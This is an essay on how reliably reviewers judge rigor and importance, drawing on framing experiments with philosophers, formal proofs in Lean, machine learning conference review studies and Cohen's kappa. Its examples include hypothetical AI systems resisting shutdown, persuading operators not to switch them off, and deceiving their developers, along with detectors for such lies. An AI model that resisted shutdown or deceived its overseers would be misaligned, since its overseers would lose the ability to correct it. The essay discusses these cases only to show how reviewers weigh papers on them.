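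In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one puzzle, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In a second version, someone can save the five only by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. In a third, a lever drops the victim onto the track. Each participant saw the switch case and one of the others, and rated both actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

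People who saw the switch case first gave it an average rating of 3.2, while those who saw it second gave it 4.2. This order effect was not detectably smaller among philosophers. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two actions equally when the switch case came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

The wording of a problem had an even larger effect. Participants imagined a disease that would probably kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident. In the disease case, one program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. When the researchers described the options by how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they described the same options by how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

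These percentages also show how wording can affect agreement. Two randomly chosen philosophers who both read the "die" version would give the same answer about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²), but only about 40% of the time if one of them read the "saved" version instead. Some of the agreement in the first case therefore comes from shared wording rather than insight into the problem.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the effects, and the effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems. The second study did not replicate the 2012 finding that the order of the cases influenced whether philosophers later endorsed a general principle about using one person's death as a means to save others.

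The results of a later study were slightly more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. By a strict statistical criterion, one kind influenced the philosophers and two influenced the laypeople. The average effect across all five was smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, but that identifying those cases requires experiments.

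All of these experiments compare philosophers with other people, not philosophers at highly rated departments with philosophers elsewhere, so the most respected philosophers may still be more reliable. The experiments also test judgments about short imaginary cases, which is a different skill from checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an earlier study in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than several other groups, including schoolteachers. A philosopher may therefore judge an argument's logic well even if she is a poor judge of premises that rest on her reaction to a case.

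### From departments to single papers

Philosophers who rate departments largely agree about which are best, but that is weak evidence that two referees would agree about a paper. Healy compared group averages, which can match closely even when individuals differ a great deal. The Philosophical Gourmet Report warns students that individual ratings of the same department vary widely and that "idiosyncrasy abounds, even at top departments".

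A standard formula shows how large the difference can be. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of *r*, the average scores of two separate groups of *n* similar raters have a correlation of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). If *r* is only 0.3, the averages of two groups of 50 raters have a correlation of about 0.96, and the two rankings look almost the same. With two raters in each group, the correlation is about 0.46. Hundreds of people may rate a department, but usually two or three at most rate a paper.

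A department's score also averages over many people, and each person's reputation averages over many papers, so one weak article hardly affects either. Lee and Schunn mention social science studies in which reviewers agreed on the criteria for good research but agreed little on whether a given manuscript met them.

Reputation can even get in the way of judging a paper. Lee and Schunn describe an experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted articles that leading psychology journals had already published to the same journals, under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, often for "serious methodological flaws". Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any articles under prestigious names for comparison, so the rejections may be due to prestige bias, inconsistent reviewing, or both.

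Knowing who the better philosopher is helps a little in judging a single paper. Suppose everyone correctly agrees that one author is better than another, because 80% of her papers are rigorous and only 60% of his are. If an editor picks one paper by each at random, there is a 32% chance that hers is rigorous and his isn't, and a 12% chance of the reverse. Otherwise, both papers are rigorous or neither is. The editor would be right to think her paper more likely to be rigorous, but would still have to read it, because one in five of her papers isn't, and the editor can't tell which from her reputation.

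## Rigor, and why it does not settle correctness

Suppose an editor herself reads the paper from the earlier example, on whether AI systems that learn from very long tasks will resist shutdown. She can check its rigor in parts.

A reader checking an argument for rigor first looks for missing premises. If the author goes straight from "these systems will have long-term goals" to "these systems will resist shutdown", he is also assuming that shutdown would get in the way of those goals, and he should say so. Next she checks whether the inference is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are, which she can do without an opinion about AI. The method also has to suit the question. A survey may show what researchers expect such systems to do, but it is weak evidence of what the systems will do.

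The author should answer the objections that people in the field already know. He has to respond to the point the objectors actually make, but he doesn't have to win them over. His claims should also be no stronger than their support. "The systems will resist shutdown" is too strong if he has argued only that each of four premises is more likely true than not.

Some of these checks leave more room for judgment than others. Reviewers can usually settle whether a short argument is valid, but they may disagree about which objections need an answer, or about a method, as philosophers do about experimental philosophy. Comparing claims with their support is the hardest check to keep separate from judging correctness. A reviewer who finds a premise absurd will be tempted to say that nothing supports it, when she should ask whether the author's reasons would carry weight with someone undecided.

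### A valid argument and its reversal

Two papers can pass all of these checks and still contradict each other. Stoljar, in *Realism v Equilibrism about Philosophy*, discusses a dispute about illusionism, the view that pain is an illusion. Illusionists accept that people believe they feel pain, but hold that such beliefs are always false. Their critics often reply:

1. I am in pain.
2. If I am in pain, illusionism is false.
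3. Therefore, illusionism is false.

An illusionist can keep the second premise, which follows from the definition of illusionism, and turn the argument around:

1. Illusionism is true.
2. If I am in pain, illusionism is false.
3. Therefore, I am not in pain.

Both arguments are valid, but at most one of them has only true premises. The critic is more certain of her pain than of any theory that denies it, while the illusionist trusts his reasons for the theory more than he trusts introspection. He can write a paper explaining why people would believe they were in pain if they weren't, she can write one defending introspection, and a referee could find both rigorous.

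Philosophers call the critic's argument Moorean, after G. E. Moore, who argued against skepticism from the fact that he had hands. David Lewis thought that some everyday beliefs were secure enough to use this way. Nolan, in *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, doubts that any interesting belief is so secure that we can dismiss every argument against it. He still gives common sense a lot of weight, but he thinks philosophers should be free to move away from it as they learn more.

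The dispute over Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Two-boxers rely on the principle that a rational choice depends only on what it can still cause. One-boxers are sure that taking both boxes is a mistake, so they reject the principle.

Each side can also support its answer with a correct calculation. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. People who take one box get $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000), and people who take both get $11,000 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000). Two-boxers accept these averages but think they are the wrong basis for the choice. If the chance that the closed box already contains the million is *q*, taking it alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*. A referee can verify both calculations and still not know which one the choice should be based on.

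### How doubts about premises add up

Few arguments have premises as simple as "I am in pain". Suppose a valid argument has four independent premises and a reader gives each an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For the argument alone to make its conclusion 90% likely, each premise would need to be more than 97% likely.

The 41% is a minimum, because a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails. If the reader gives the conclusion a 30% chance of being true when at least one premise is false, its overall probability is about 59% (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.3). The premises may also depend on one another. If they tend to be true or false together, the chance that all four are true could be as high as 80%. If at most one can be false at a time, that chance is 20%.

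Small disagreements about premises can also add up to opposite judgments of the conclusion, even between readers who may both find the paper rigorous. The earlier reader of the shutdown paper gave each premise a 70% chance and judged the conclusion probably false. A reviewer who also treated the premises as independent but gave each a 90% chance would put the conclusion at 66% and judge it probably true.

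This arithmetic can make a rigorous paper look worse than a careless one. An author who writes out all four premises invites the reader to doubt each of them. If the author states only one, the argument may seem 80% likely to be right, although it depends on the other three premises and is open to the same doubts.

### What an argument can achieve

Lewis thought philosophers could hardly ever refute a theory conclusively. Someone can nearly always keep a theory by accepting something else that sounds implausible, and an argument can show what that is. After all the arguments and counterexamples, Lewis wrote, we still have to decide "which prices are worth paying".

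He himself accepted a theory that conflicts with common sense. According to this theory, his best known, every way the world could have been is a world just as real as ours. He considered the conflict a serious drawback, but thought the theory explained enough to be worth accepting, provided no theory with less serious drawbacks could explain as much.

If Lewis is right, a referee should check that an author has been honest about a theory's drawbacks, but doesn't have to find them acceptable. Nolan, who like Chalmers and Carlsmith is giving an impression, says that even people who strongly disagree with Lewis's conclusions often recognize the quality of his philosophy. But he also says that professional philosophers find it hard to agree on the quality of different pieces of work.

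Nolan's main complaint about Lewis's method is that Lewis doesn't explain how to weigh a theory's costs and benefits. He never gave a full list of them or said how much each should count, and working that out could be harder than answering the philosophical questions. It is also unclear why clarity, for example, should make a theory more likely to be true. Two reviewers could therefore agree on everything that counts for and against a theory and still disagree about whether to believe it.

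Another critic, Richard Cartwright, objected to Lewis's remark that philosophy becomes "a matter of opinion" once the competing theories are fully worked out. According to Stoljar, Cartwright thought that people who still disagree at that point have more philosophy to do, because they need to find out why they disagree. Stoljar thinks both men believed that philosophy aims at truth but differed over whether informed people could reach a final impasse. Lewis thought they could, and that they could then reasonably keep their beliefs.

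In *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, Beebee (2018) borrows from Lewis but gives up more than he did. She thinks philosophers should stop aiming at knowledge and look for "equilibria", coherent sets of views that can withstand examination. Stoljar objects that philosophical arguments often start from ordinary facts. If you believe you are in pain and see that illusionism is therefore false, you should believe it is false, not merely adopt that conclusion because it fits with your other views.

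In *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine*, Beebee (2025) compares the philosophy profession to a machine for producing theories that meet fairly rigorous standards. She says that more than one theory currently meets them on almost any topic. She adds that an author's beliefs do not make an argument better or worse. A reviewer could therefore assess an AI system's argument without deciding whether the system believes anything.

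Peter van Inwagen expects more of a successful argument than Lewis does. Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, describes van Inwagen's test. Two people debate a claim with unlimited time before an audience of ideal agnostics, who are intelligent, objective and initially neutral. An argument for the claim succeeds if its proponent could use it to convince the audience despite a highly skilled opponent's objections. Van Inwagen thinks no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion passes, because if one did, philosophers would probably disagree less than they do.

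McGrath and Kelly, in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, object both to the test and to what van Inwagen infers from disagreement. Hanna objects that the test doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be to convince the audience of agnostics. Van Inwagen compares this audience to a criminal jury, which needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But a jury is also deciding whether to punish someone, while the agnostics are only deciding what to believe. Hanna suggests a weaker standard, perhaps that the conclusion is more likely true than not, or substantially more likely.

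Whether an argument counts as successful can depend on the standard used. If an argument has four independent premises, each 90% likely, its conclusion is at least 66% likely. That meets the standard of "more likely than not" but leaves plenty of reasonable doubt. Hanna also says a successful argument need not end widespread disagreement, since it could give some people knowledge while others remain unconvinced.

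Van Inwagen's choice of audience is useful even if his test is too strict. In *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2007) note that people debating free will often answer an argument by saying that someone on the other side would reject a premise. They consider this too high a standard and think arguments should address a neutral agnostic instead of a committed opponent. If they are right, a referee shouldn't reject the argument from pain just because an illusionist would deny being in pain.

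Even an argument that every reasonable person should accept can have a false conclusion. In *Knockdown Arguments*, Ballantyne (2013) defines a knockdown argument roughly as one that nobody could understand and reject without being strongly irrational. He thinks nineteenth-century physicists probably had such arguments for the aether.

### Proofs a computer can check

Van Inwagen writes that a proper mathematical proof should convince anyone who can follow it, and that philosophical arguments are not like that (quoted in the blog post *the inveterate provisionality of 17*, 2015).

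People can still make mistakes when they check a proof. Someone who judges each step correctly 99.99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of judging all the steps in a 10,000-step proof correctly, if the errors are independent. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing a formal proof, which is checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A computer usually does the checking, often with a program called Lean.

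In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct after several independent programs had checked it. Mathematicians could be sure of the theorem before they could explain the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was posted the day after that and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

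Proof checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends running several checkers, because they are unlikely to share a bug. He has also written a checker that comes with a proof of correctness.

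A checked proof settles a theorem because mathematicians already accept the axioms it starts from. Philosophers rarely have premises that they all accept. Someone could easily write both arguments about pain in Lean, with "I am in pain" as an assumption in one and "illusionism is true" in the other. Lean would accept both, because both are valid.

### When a definition misses the idea

A checker also doesn't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematics blog Xena gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. One natural Lean version of this claim is well-formed, so Lean accepts it, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

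In this case people would soon notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, since Lean will accept the proof and people may think it establishes the harder theorem.

Finding such mistakes can take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To confirm that Axiom proved the right theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

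Formal alignment research often has to begin by defining an idea that nobody has made precise, whereas mathematicians know which theorem Axiom meant to prove. Suppose a researcher calls an AI system "shutdown-safe" if it never disables its off switch, and proves that a certain training method always produces shutdown-safe systems. A system that talks its operators out of using the switch would meet this definition. So she changes the definition to require that the system never lower the chance that someone will switch it off. Now a system that corrects a fault in its own work doesn't meet the definition, because the correction gives its operators less reason to switch it off.

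Lean can check theorems about either definition, but reviewers have to think of cases like these to discover that neither captures the idea. In Carlsmith's terms, checking the proof is normal science and judging the definition is conceptual research. The definition is often the paper's main contribution, so reviewers may be certain that the proof is correct and still disagree about whether they have learned anything about shutdown from the paper.

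Mathematicians can still have good reasons to accept a definition. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others tried to define what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Their definitions looked very different, but mathematicians proved them equivalent, and nobody has found a clear counterexample. Nearly all experts now accept Church's thesis, the claim that these definitions capture the informal idea. Ballantyne quotes van Inwagen, who recalled that he once thought there was a conclusive argument for the thesis but changed his mind when he learned that an important authority, László Kalmár, doubted it.

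### Two hard cases

Researchers can also measure the wrong thing carefully. Suppose they want to know whether a training method makes a model more honest. They ask it 2,000 factual questions before and after training, repeat the experiment several times and analyze the results correctly. The share of false answers falls from 30% to 20%. But a model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the true one, so the training may have taught it more facts without making it more honest.

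The paper is rigorous if the researchers conclude only that the model gives fewer false answers, but not if they conclude from the same experiment that it has become more honest, because the method doesn't suit that question. A reviewer who checks only the statistics would miss the difference.

A formal proof can also prove something other than a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, including 290 theorems with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. A reader who assumes that it does will have more confidence in the conjecture than the Lean check supports.

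A loosely argued paper can also turn out to be right. In 1735 Leonhard Euler announced the exact value of the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which several leading mathematicians had tried and failed to find. He started from the function sin(*x*)/*x*, which equals 1 − *x*²/6 + … and is zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. A polynomial that equals 1 at *x* = 0 is a product of factors determined by its zeros. Euler assumed the same was true of sin(*x*)/*x* and wrote it as (1 − *x*²/π²)(1 − *x*²/4π²)(1 − *x*²/9π²)… Multiplying this out gives an *x*² coefficient of −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π², which has to equal −1/6. The sum is therefore π²/6.

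Euler's answer is correct, but his method isn't valid in general. Multiplying his function by e^(*x*²) leaves its zeros where they are but changes the coefficient of *x*² from −1/6 to +5/6. The same method would then give a negative value for a sum of positive numbers. Mathematicians later proved that the method works for Euler's original function.

A strict referee would have told Euler to call his result a conjecture. The conjecture would have been well supported, because he had already calculated the sum to six decimal places and the digits matched. An author with an equally good idea about how future AI systems will behave has no comparable calculation to check it against. A referee who insists on rigor will reject some true conclusions of this kind, and at the time she can't tell them from the false ones.

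## Importance, and why competent judges split on it

Whether a paper is important depends on what the reader wants from it. Consider a paper on detecting deceptive AI that trains 20 language models to lie about certain facts, then builds a detector that reads the models' internal activity. The detector catches 95% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers. A developer who wants to avoid releasing a dangerous model and a scientist who wants to know how language models represent facts may both value the paper, but they would rank it differently against other papers.

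Once a reviewer has settled on a goal, she still has to estimate how much the paper's question matters, how much its answer changes what people should do, and how much later work it will make possible.

All three involve both forecasts and values. How much the question matters depends on how likely AI systems are to deceive their developers, which is a forecast, and on how bad that would be compared with other harms, which is a value judgment. How much the answer changes depends on what other detectors developers will have and on how they should weigh missed lies against false alarms, since a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would raise 10,000 false alarms per million honest answers. Estimating later work mostly means forecasting what other researchers will do, but the reviewer also has to decide which of that work would be worth having.

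Events can eventually correct a forecast, but people may go on disagreeing about values even when they know all the facts.

### Shared standards and different rankings

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, listed three criteria scientists use to judge a contribution. It has to be plausible. It should have scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance for the wider system of knowledge, and the interest of the subject itself. It should also be original, and Polanyi measured originality by how much the contribution would surprise other scientists.

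A contribution can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Polanyi thought biology was less accurate than physics but made up for it with a more interesting subject, and he considered the discovery of Neptune daring and ingenious but of no great systematic importance. The criteria also conflict, since plausibility and scientific value favor work that fits current opinion, while originality favors work that departs from it. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh reported experiments that, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none believed the results or thought them worth repeating, and he concluded that they had apparently missed nothing.

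Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, explains in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* how scientists with the same standards can still prefer different theories. He names five standards: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). They are imprecise, so people can reasonably apply them differently. For example, Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's if one counted the circles needed to explain roughly how the planets move, but not if one counted the work astronomers actually did to calculate where a planet would be on a given night.

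The standards can also conflict, and even a single standard can support both sides of a dispute. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists who cared only about accuracy still had to decide which of these facts was more important to explain.

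In *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, Lichtenstein (2021) argues that many such disputes are really about which theory is worth pursuing. When Copernicus began, he had no sun-centered system to compare with Ptolemy's, so he had to bet that he could build a better one. Later astronomers largely agreed about the strengths and weaknesses of his system, including its conflict with the physics of the day. Some adapted his techniques to an earth-centered system, while others set out to develop a new physics. They disagreed about the theory's prospects, which is close to disagreeing about how much later work a paper will make possible.

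### Whether the argument applies to rigor

Part of Kuhn's argument about theories also applies to the rigor of a single paper. Rigor too has several components, and some are imprecise, such as which objections an author needs to answer. The components can also conflict. The detector paper uses planted lies, so there is no doubt about when a model was lying, but these lies may differ from those a model would tell on its own. One reviewer may care more about the tight control and another about the lack of realism.

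Even so, reviewers have less room to disagree about rigor. Great scope can make up for a theory's modest accuracy, but an invalid inference is still invalid however clearly the premises are stated. Reviewers also get the same result from some checks. Kuhn notes that Earth-centered and Sun-centered astronomy were both internally consistent, so that test gave nobody a reason to prefer either.

Authors can also settle many disputes about rigor by claiming less. If the detector paper claims only that its detector catches planted lies, both reviewers can accept the claim. But the narrower claim is less important, and authors have no similar way to settle a dispute about importance. This suggests that reviewers should agree more about whether a paper is rigorous enough than about how much it matters. They may still disagree if they have to grade rigor on a fine scale, because then they have to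 weigh its components against one another.

### A 25-fold difference

Suppose two reviewers agree that the detector paper is rigorous. One thinks there is a 2% chance that AI systems will deceive their developers in ways that could do serious harm, and the other thinks the chance is 50%. The detector helps only if such deception happens, and the reviewers agree on how much good it would do in that case. The paper is therefore worth 25 times as much to the second reviewer as to the first.

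The paper can't close this gap because its experiments measure how well the detector finds planted lies, but not how often future systems will lie unprompted. If the detector caught 99% of the lies instead of 95%, *V* would rise, but this would raise both estimates in the same proportion.

The gap can also lead the reviewers to rank two papers in opposite orders. Suppose *V* is 1,000 units of good, and both reviewers are sure that a paper on sycophancy will do 100 units of good. The detector paper is worth 20 units to one reviewer and 500 to the other, so they would fund different papers even though they share the same values and found no flaw in either paper.

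Evidence from elsewhere could bring the two reviewers closer. Suppose researchers found an AI system deceiving its developers without being trained to, and both reviewers thought this finding ten times as likely if the threat is real than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first reviewer's probability that the threat is real would rise from 2% to about 17%, and the second's from 50% to about 91%. Their estimates of the detector paper's importance would then differ about fivefold. But they might not agree that the finding is ten times as likely, since that is a conceptual question too.

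### How well reviewers forecast influence

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the program of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested how consistent its decisions were. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 37.5%.

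Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalyzed these data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* and estimated that, after adjusting for reviewers who tended to score high or low overall, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions particular to each reviewer.

Reviewers scored each paper's quality from 1 to 10 and judged whether the paper might have a major impact on part of the field or was incremental, however well executed. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55 for quality and only 0.27 for impact. The impact question had only two possible answers, which could explain some of the difference. Reviewers also considered originality and significance when scoring quality, so that score didn't measure rigor alone.

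Cortes and Lawrence then counted citations to the conference's 414 accepted papers over the following seven years, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers didn't dominate. The quality score had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05). The impact score correlated weakly (0.16), accounting for less than 3% of the variation. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25), perhaps because clear writing both reassures reviewers and attracts citations.

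They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Among these, quality scores had a correlation of 0.22 with citations, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the strongest. Still, one rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

The figures for accepted papers partly reflect selection, because nearly all of those papers had high scores and correlations shrink when scores cover a narrow range. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball less well among professional players than among people in general. Inconsistency between reviewers also limits how well their scores can predict anything. But if two committees' impact scores have a correlation of 0.27, one committee's scores could still correlate with citations at up to about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27), so inconsistency alone probably doesn't explain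 the correlation of 0.16.

When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees split on 23%, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They agreed much less about which papers to highlight with a talk or a "spotlight", a choice that depends partly on how many people a paper will interest. One committee picked 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common, though two random selections of those sizes would share only about one. Some of the split decisions arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed, rather than from a disagreement about importance.

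Newer studies of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, also find weak links between scores and influence. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.15 between review scores and citation rates across 4,920 accepted papers. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) instead measured how far the later work that grows out of a paper departs from the work the paper built on, and found practically no correlation with review scores. Huang's measure has its own problems, since it counts only citations between ICLR submissions and ranks some award-winning papers low.

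Authors may predict their papers' citations better than reviewers do. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked researchers who had submitted several papers to a 2023 conference to rank them. Among accepted papers, authors' top choices averaged 27 citations and their bottom choices 14. When Su and colleagues sorted the same authors' papers by final review score, the top papers averaged 26 and the bottom papers 18.

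One paper with 979 citations could explain that difference. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers scored it below the same authors' other submissions. With 280 authors in the comparison, moving it to the reviewers' top group would widen the citation gap between the reviewers' top and bottom groups by up to about seven, enough to erase the authors' advantage. Rejected papers provide better evidence. Authors' top and bottom choices among them averaged 12 and 6 citations, while those with high and low review scores averaged 10 and 9. Authors may also have promoted their favorites more, which would make their forecasts partly self-fulfilling.

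*ReviewGuard* (2026) compares human reviewers with an AI reviewer designed to take account of long-term impact. Among the 1,000 most-cited papers in its sample of accepted papers, human ratings correlated with citations at 0.18, and the AI reviewer's ratings at 0.43. Papers therefore seem to contain clues about future citations that human ratings don't reflect, though conference reviewers aren't trying to predict citations. Forecasts also become easier after publication. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) found that a paper's early citations predict its later ones better than its venue does.

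Citations are a poor measure of importance in any case. They mostly reflect later research, which is only one of the three estimates. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, they don't show whether companies or governments adopted an idea. Papers on the kind of fashionable topic Hurka complained about have more potential citers, and a paper can collect citations from people explaining why it is wrong. If the detector paper persuaded one developer not to release a dangerous model, it would have been very important even if nobody cited it.

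### Chappell's questions for referees

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell worries that referees reject too many papers simply because they can think of objections. In 2023 the philosophy blog Daily Nous published his alternative in *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing*. In paraphrase, he would have referees ask:

- How interesting and original is the paper, and how philosophically important is what it explains?
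- Does it contain serious errors or oversights that the author would have to fix?
- How cogent are its main arguments?
- Would most other experts share that verdict, or could they reasonably disagree?
- How likely is the paper to shift the opinion of a reasonable, well-informed agnostic?
- Compared with the journal's other recent papers, how likely is it that people will cite it, teach it, change the debate because of it, or still remember it in a century?

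Chappell gives the most weight to interest and to how a paper compares with recent ones. He thinks comparing well is enough to justify publication in a top journal. He believes referees rely too much on their own judgments of cogency, which may be idiosyncratic. He admits nobody knows how common this is, and the referees who replied had very different habits. One had rejected nearly all of several dozen papers, mostly for ignoring the literature or obvious objections. Another, Kenny Easwaran, had recommended rejecting only 6 of 31 that year.

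Sydney Penner, who also replied, explained why even a referee who agrees with Chappell may concentrate on objections. Spotting an objection often takes little knowledge beyond the paper itself, but judging originality requires knowing the field well. Penner had sometimes found a paper illuminating and then discovered that many others had made the same point. If other referees have had this experience, a report full of objections may mean only that the referee felt unqualified to judge the paper's importance.

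The question about other experts is especially useful because referees have to separate their own reaction from the field's likely reaction, and an editor can compare the answer with a second report. The answers may not be very accurate, because philosophers predicted their colleagues' views poorly in the 2009 metasurvey. The comparison with recent papers is harder to defend as a basis for decisions. It requires the sort of forecast that machine learning reviewers make badly, and editors have to decide long before the forecast can be checked, which could take a century.

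### Whether the disagreement is useful

Kuhn saw a benefit in scientists' different preferences. According to Lichtenstein, he argued that these differences lead a community to pursue incompatible theories at the same time, which works like hedging a bet. *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities* (2012) describes this as one of his most profound arguments, and one that has been regrettably neglected.

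Suppose ten researchers are choosing between two ways to detect deception. The first has a 60% chance of working and the second has a 50% chance, the chances are independent, and five people are enough to develop either. If all ten agree that the first is more promising and work on it, they have a 60% chance of success. If they disagree and split evenly, the chance that at least one approach works is 80% (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). But if each approach needs eight people, the divided group will develop neither.

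Researchers could also spread their effort without disagreeing. If they all accepted the same estimates and could see what the others were doing, five of them could choose the second approach because the first already had enough people. Polanyi describes science similarly, comparing scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each responding to the pieces the others have just placed.

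However, deliberate spreading doesn't protect against a mistake that everyone shares. If all ten researchers wrongly gave the second approach a 1% chance, none of them would try it, but a dissenter might. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about reviewers. If committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that they don't reject the same kind of good paper every time.

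Polanyi worried that if journals in one branch of science accepted work of much less merit than journals in another, too much effort would go into the first. This could happen in alignment research if people who think deception is likely review most of the papers on it, and people who think it unlikely review most of the rest. Modest papers on deception would then get accepted more easily than better papers on other problems, and researchers who needed publications would have a reason to switch to deception.

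Inconsistent decisions also take up a lot of reviewers' time. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that reviewers spent about 188 working years on the first round for the 2027 conference. In their simulation, a second set of reviewers would have accepted only 47% of the same papers. Getting reviewers to agree doesn't necessarily improve the selection. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar changes in scores without adding new information about the papers, agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best fell from 61% to 58%.

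## Whether reviewers agree more on rigor than on importance

Several research teams have compared how much reviewers agree on rigor and on importance, and the results depend on how the teams measured agreement. Reviewers often give the same verdict on rigor, but largely because they approve of most of the work they see. When researchers correct for that, reviewers usually agree no more on rigor than on importance, even though rigor leaves less room for disagreement.

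### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 papers and call each one sound or unsound.

| | Second reviewer: sound | Second reviewer: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: sound | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First reviewer: unsound | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of papers on which the two reviewers give the same verdict, here 84% (82 + 2 out of 100). Chance alone would produce almost as much agreement, because each reviewer calls 90 papers sound. If each had picked 90 papers at random, both would have said "sound" on 81% of the papers on average (0.9 × 0.9) and "unsound" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for a total agreement of 82%.

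Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. In the example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11.

Suppose the same reviewers also say whether each paper is important, and each says yes to half of them. Both say yes to 30 papers, both say no to 30, and they disagree on the other 40. They agree on 60% of the papers and would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.20. That is almost twice the kappa for soundness, even though they agree less often about importance, a result statisticians call the kappa paradox.

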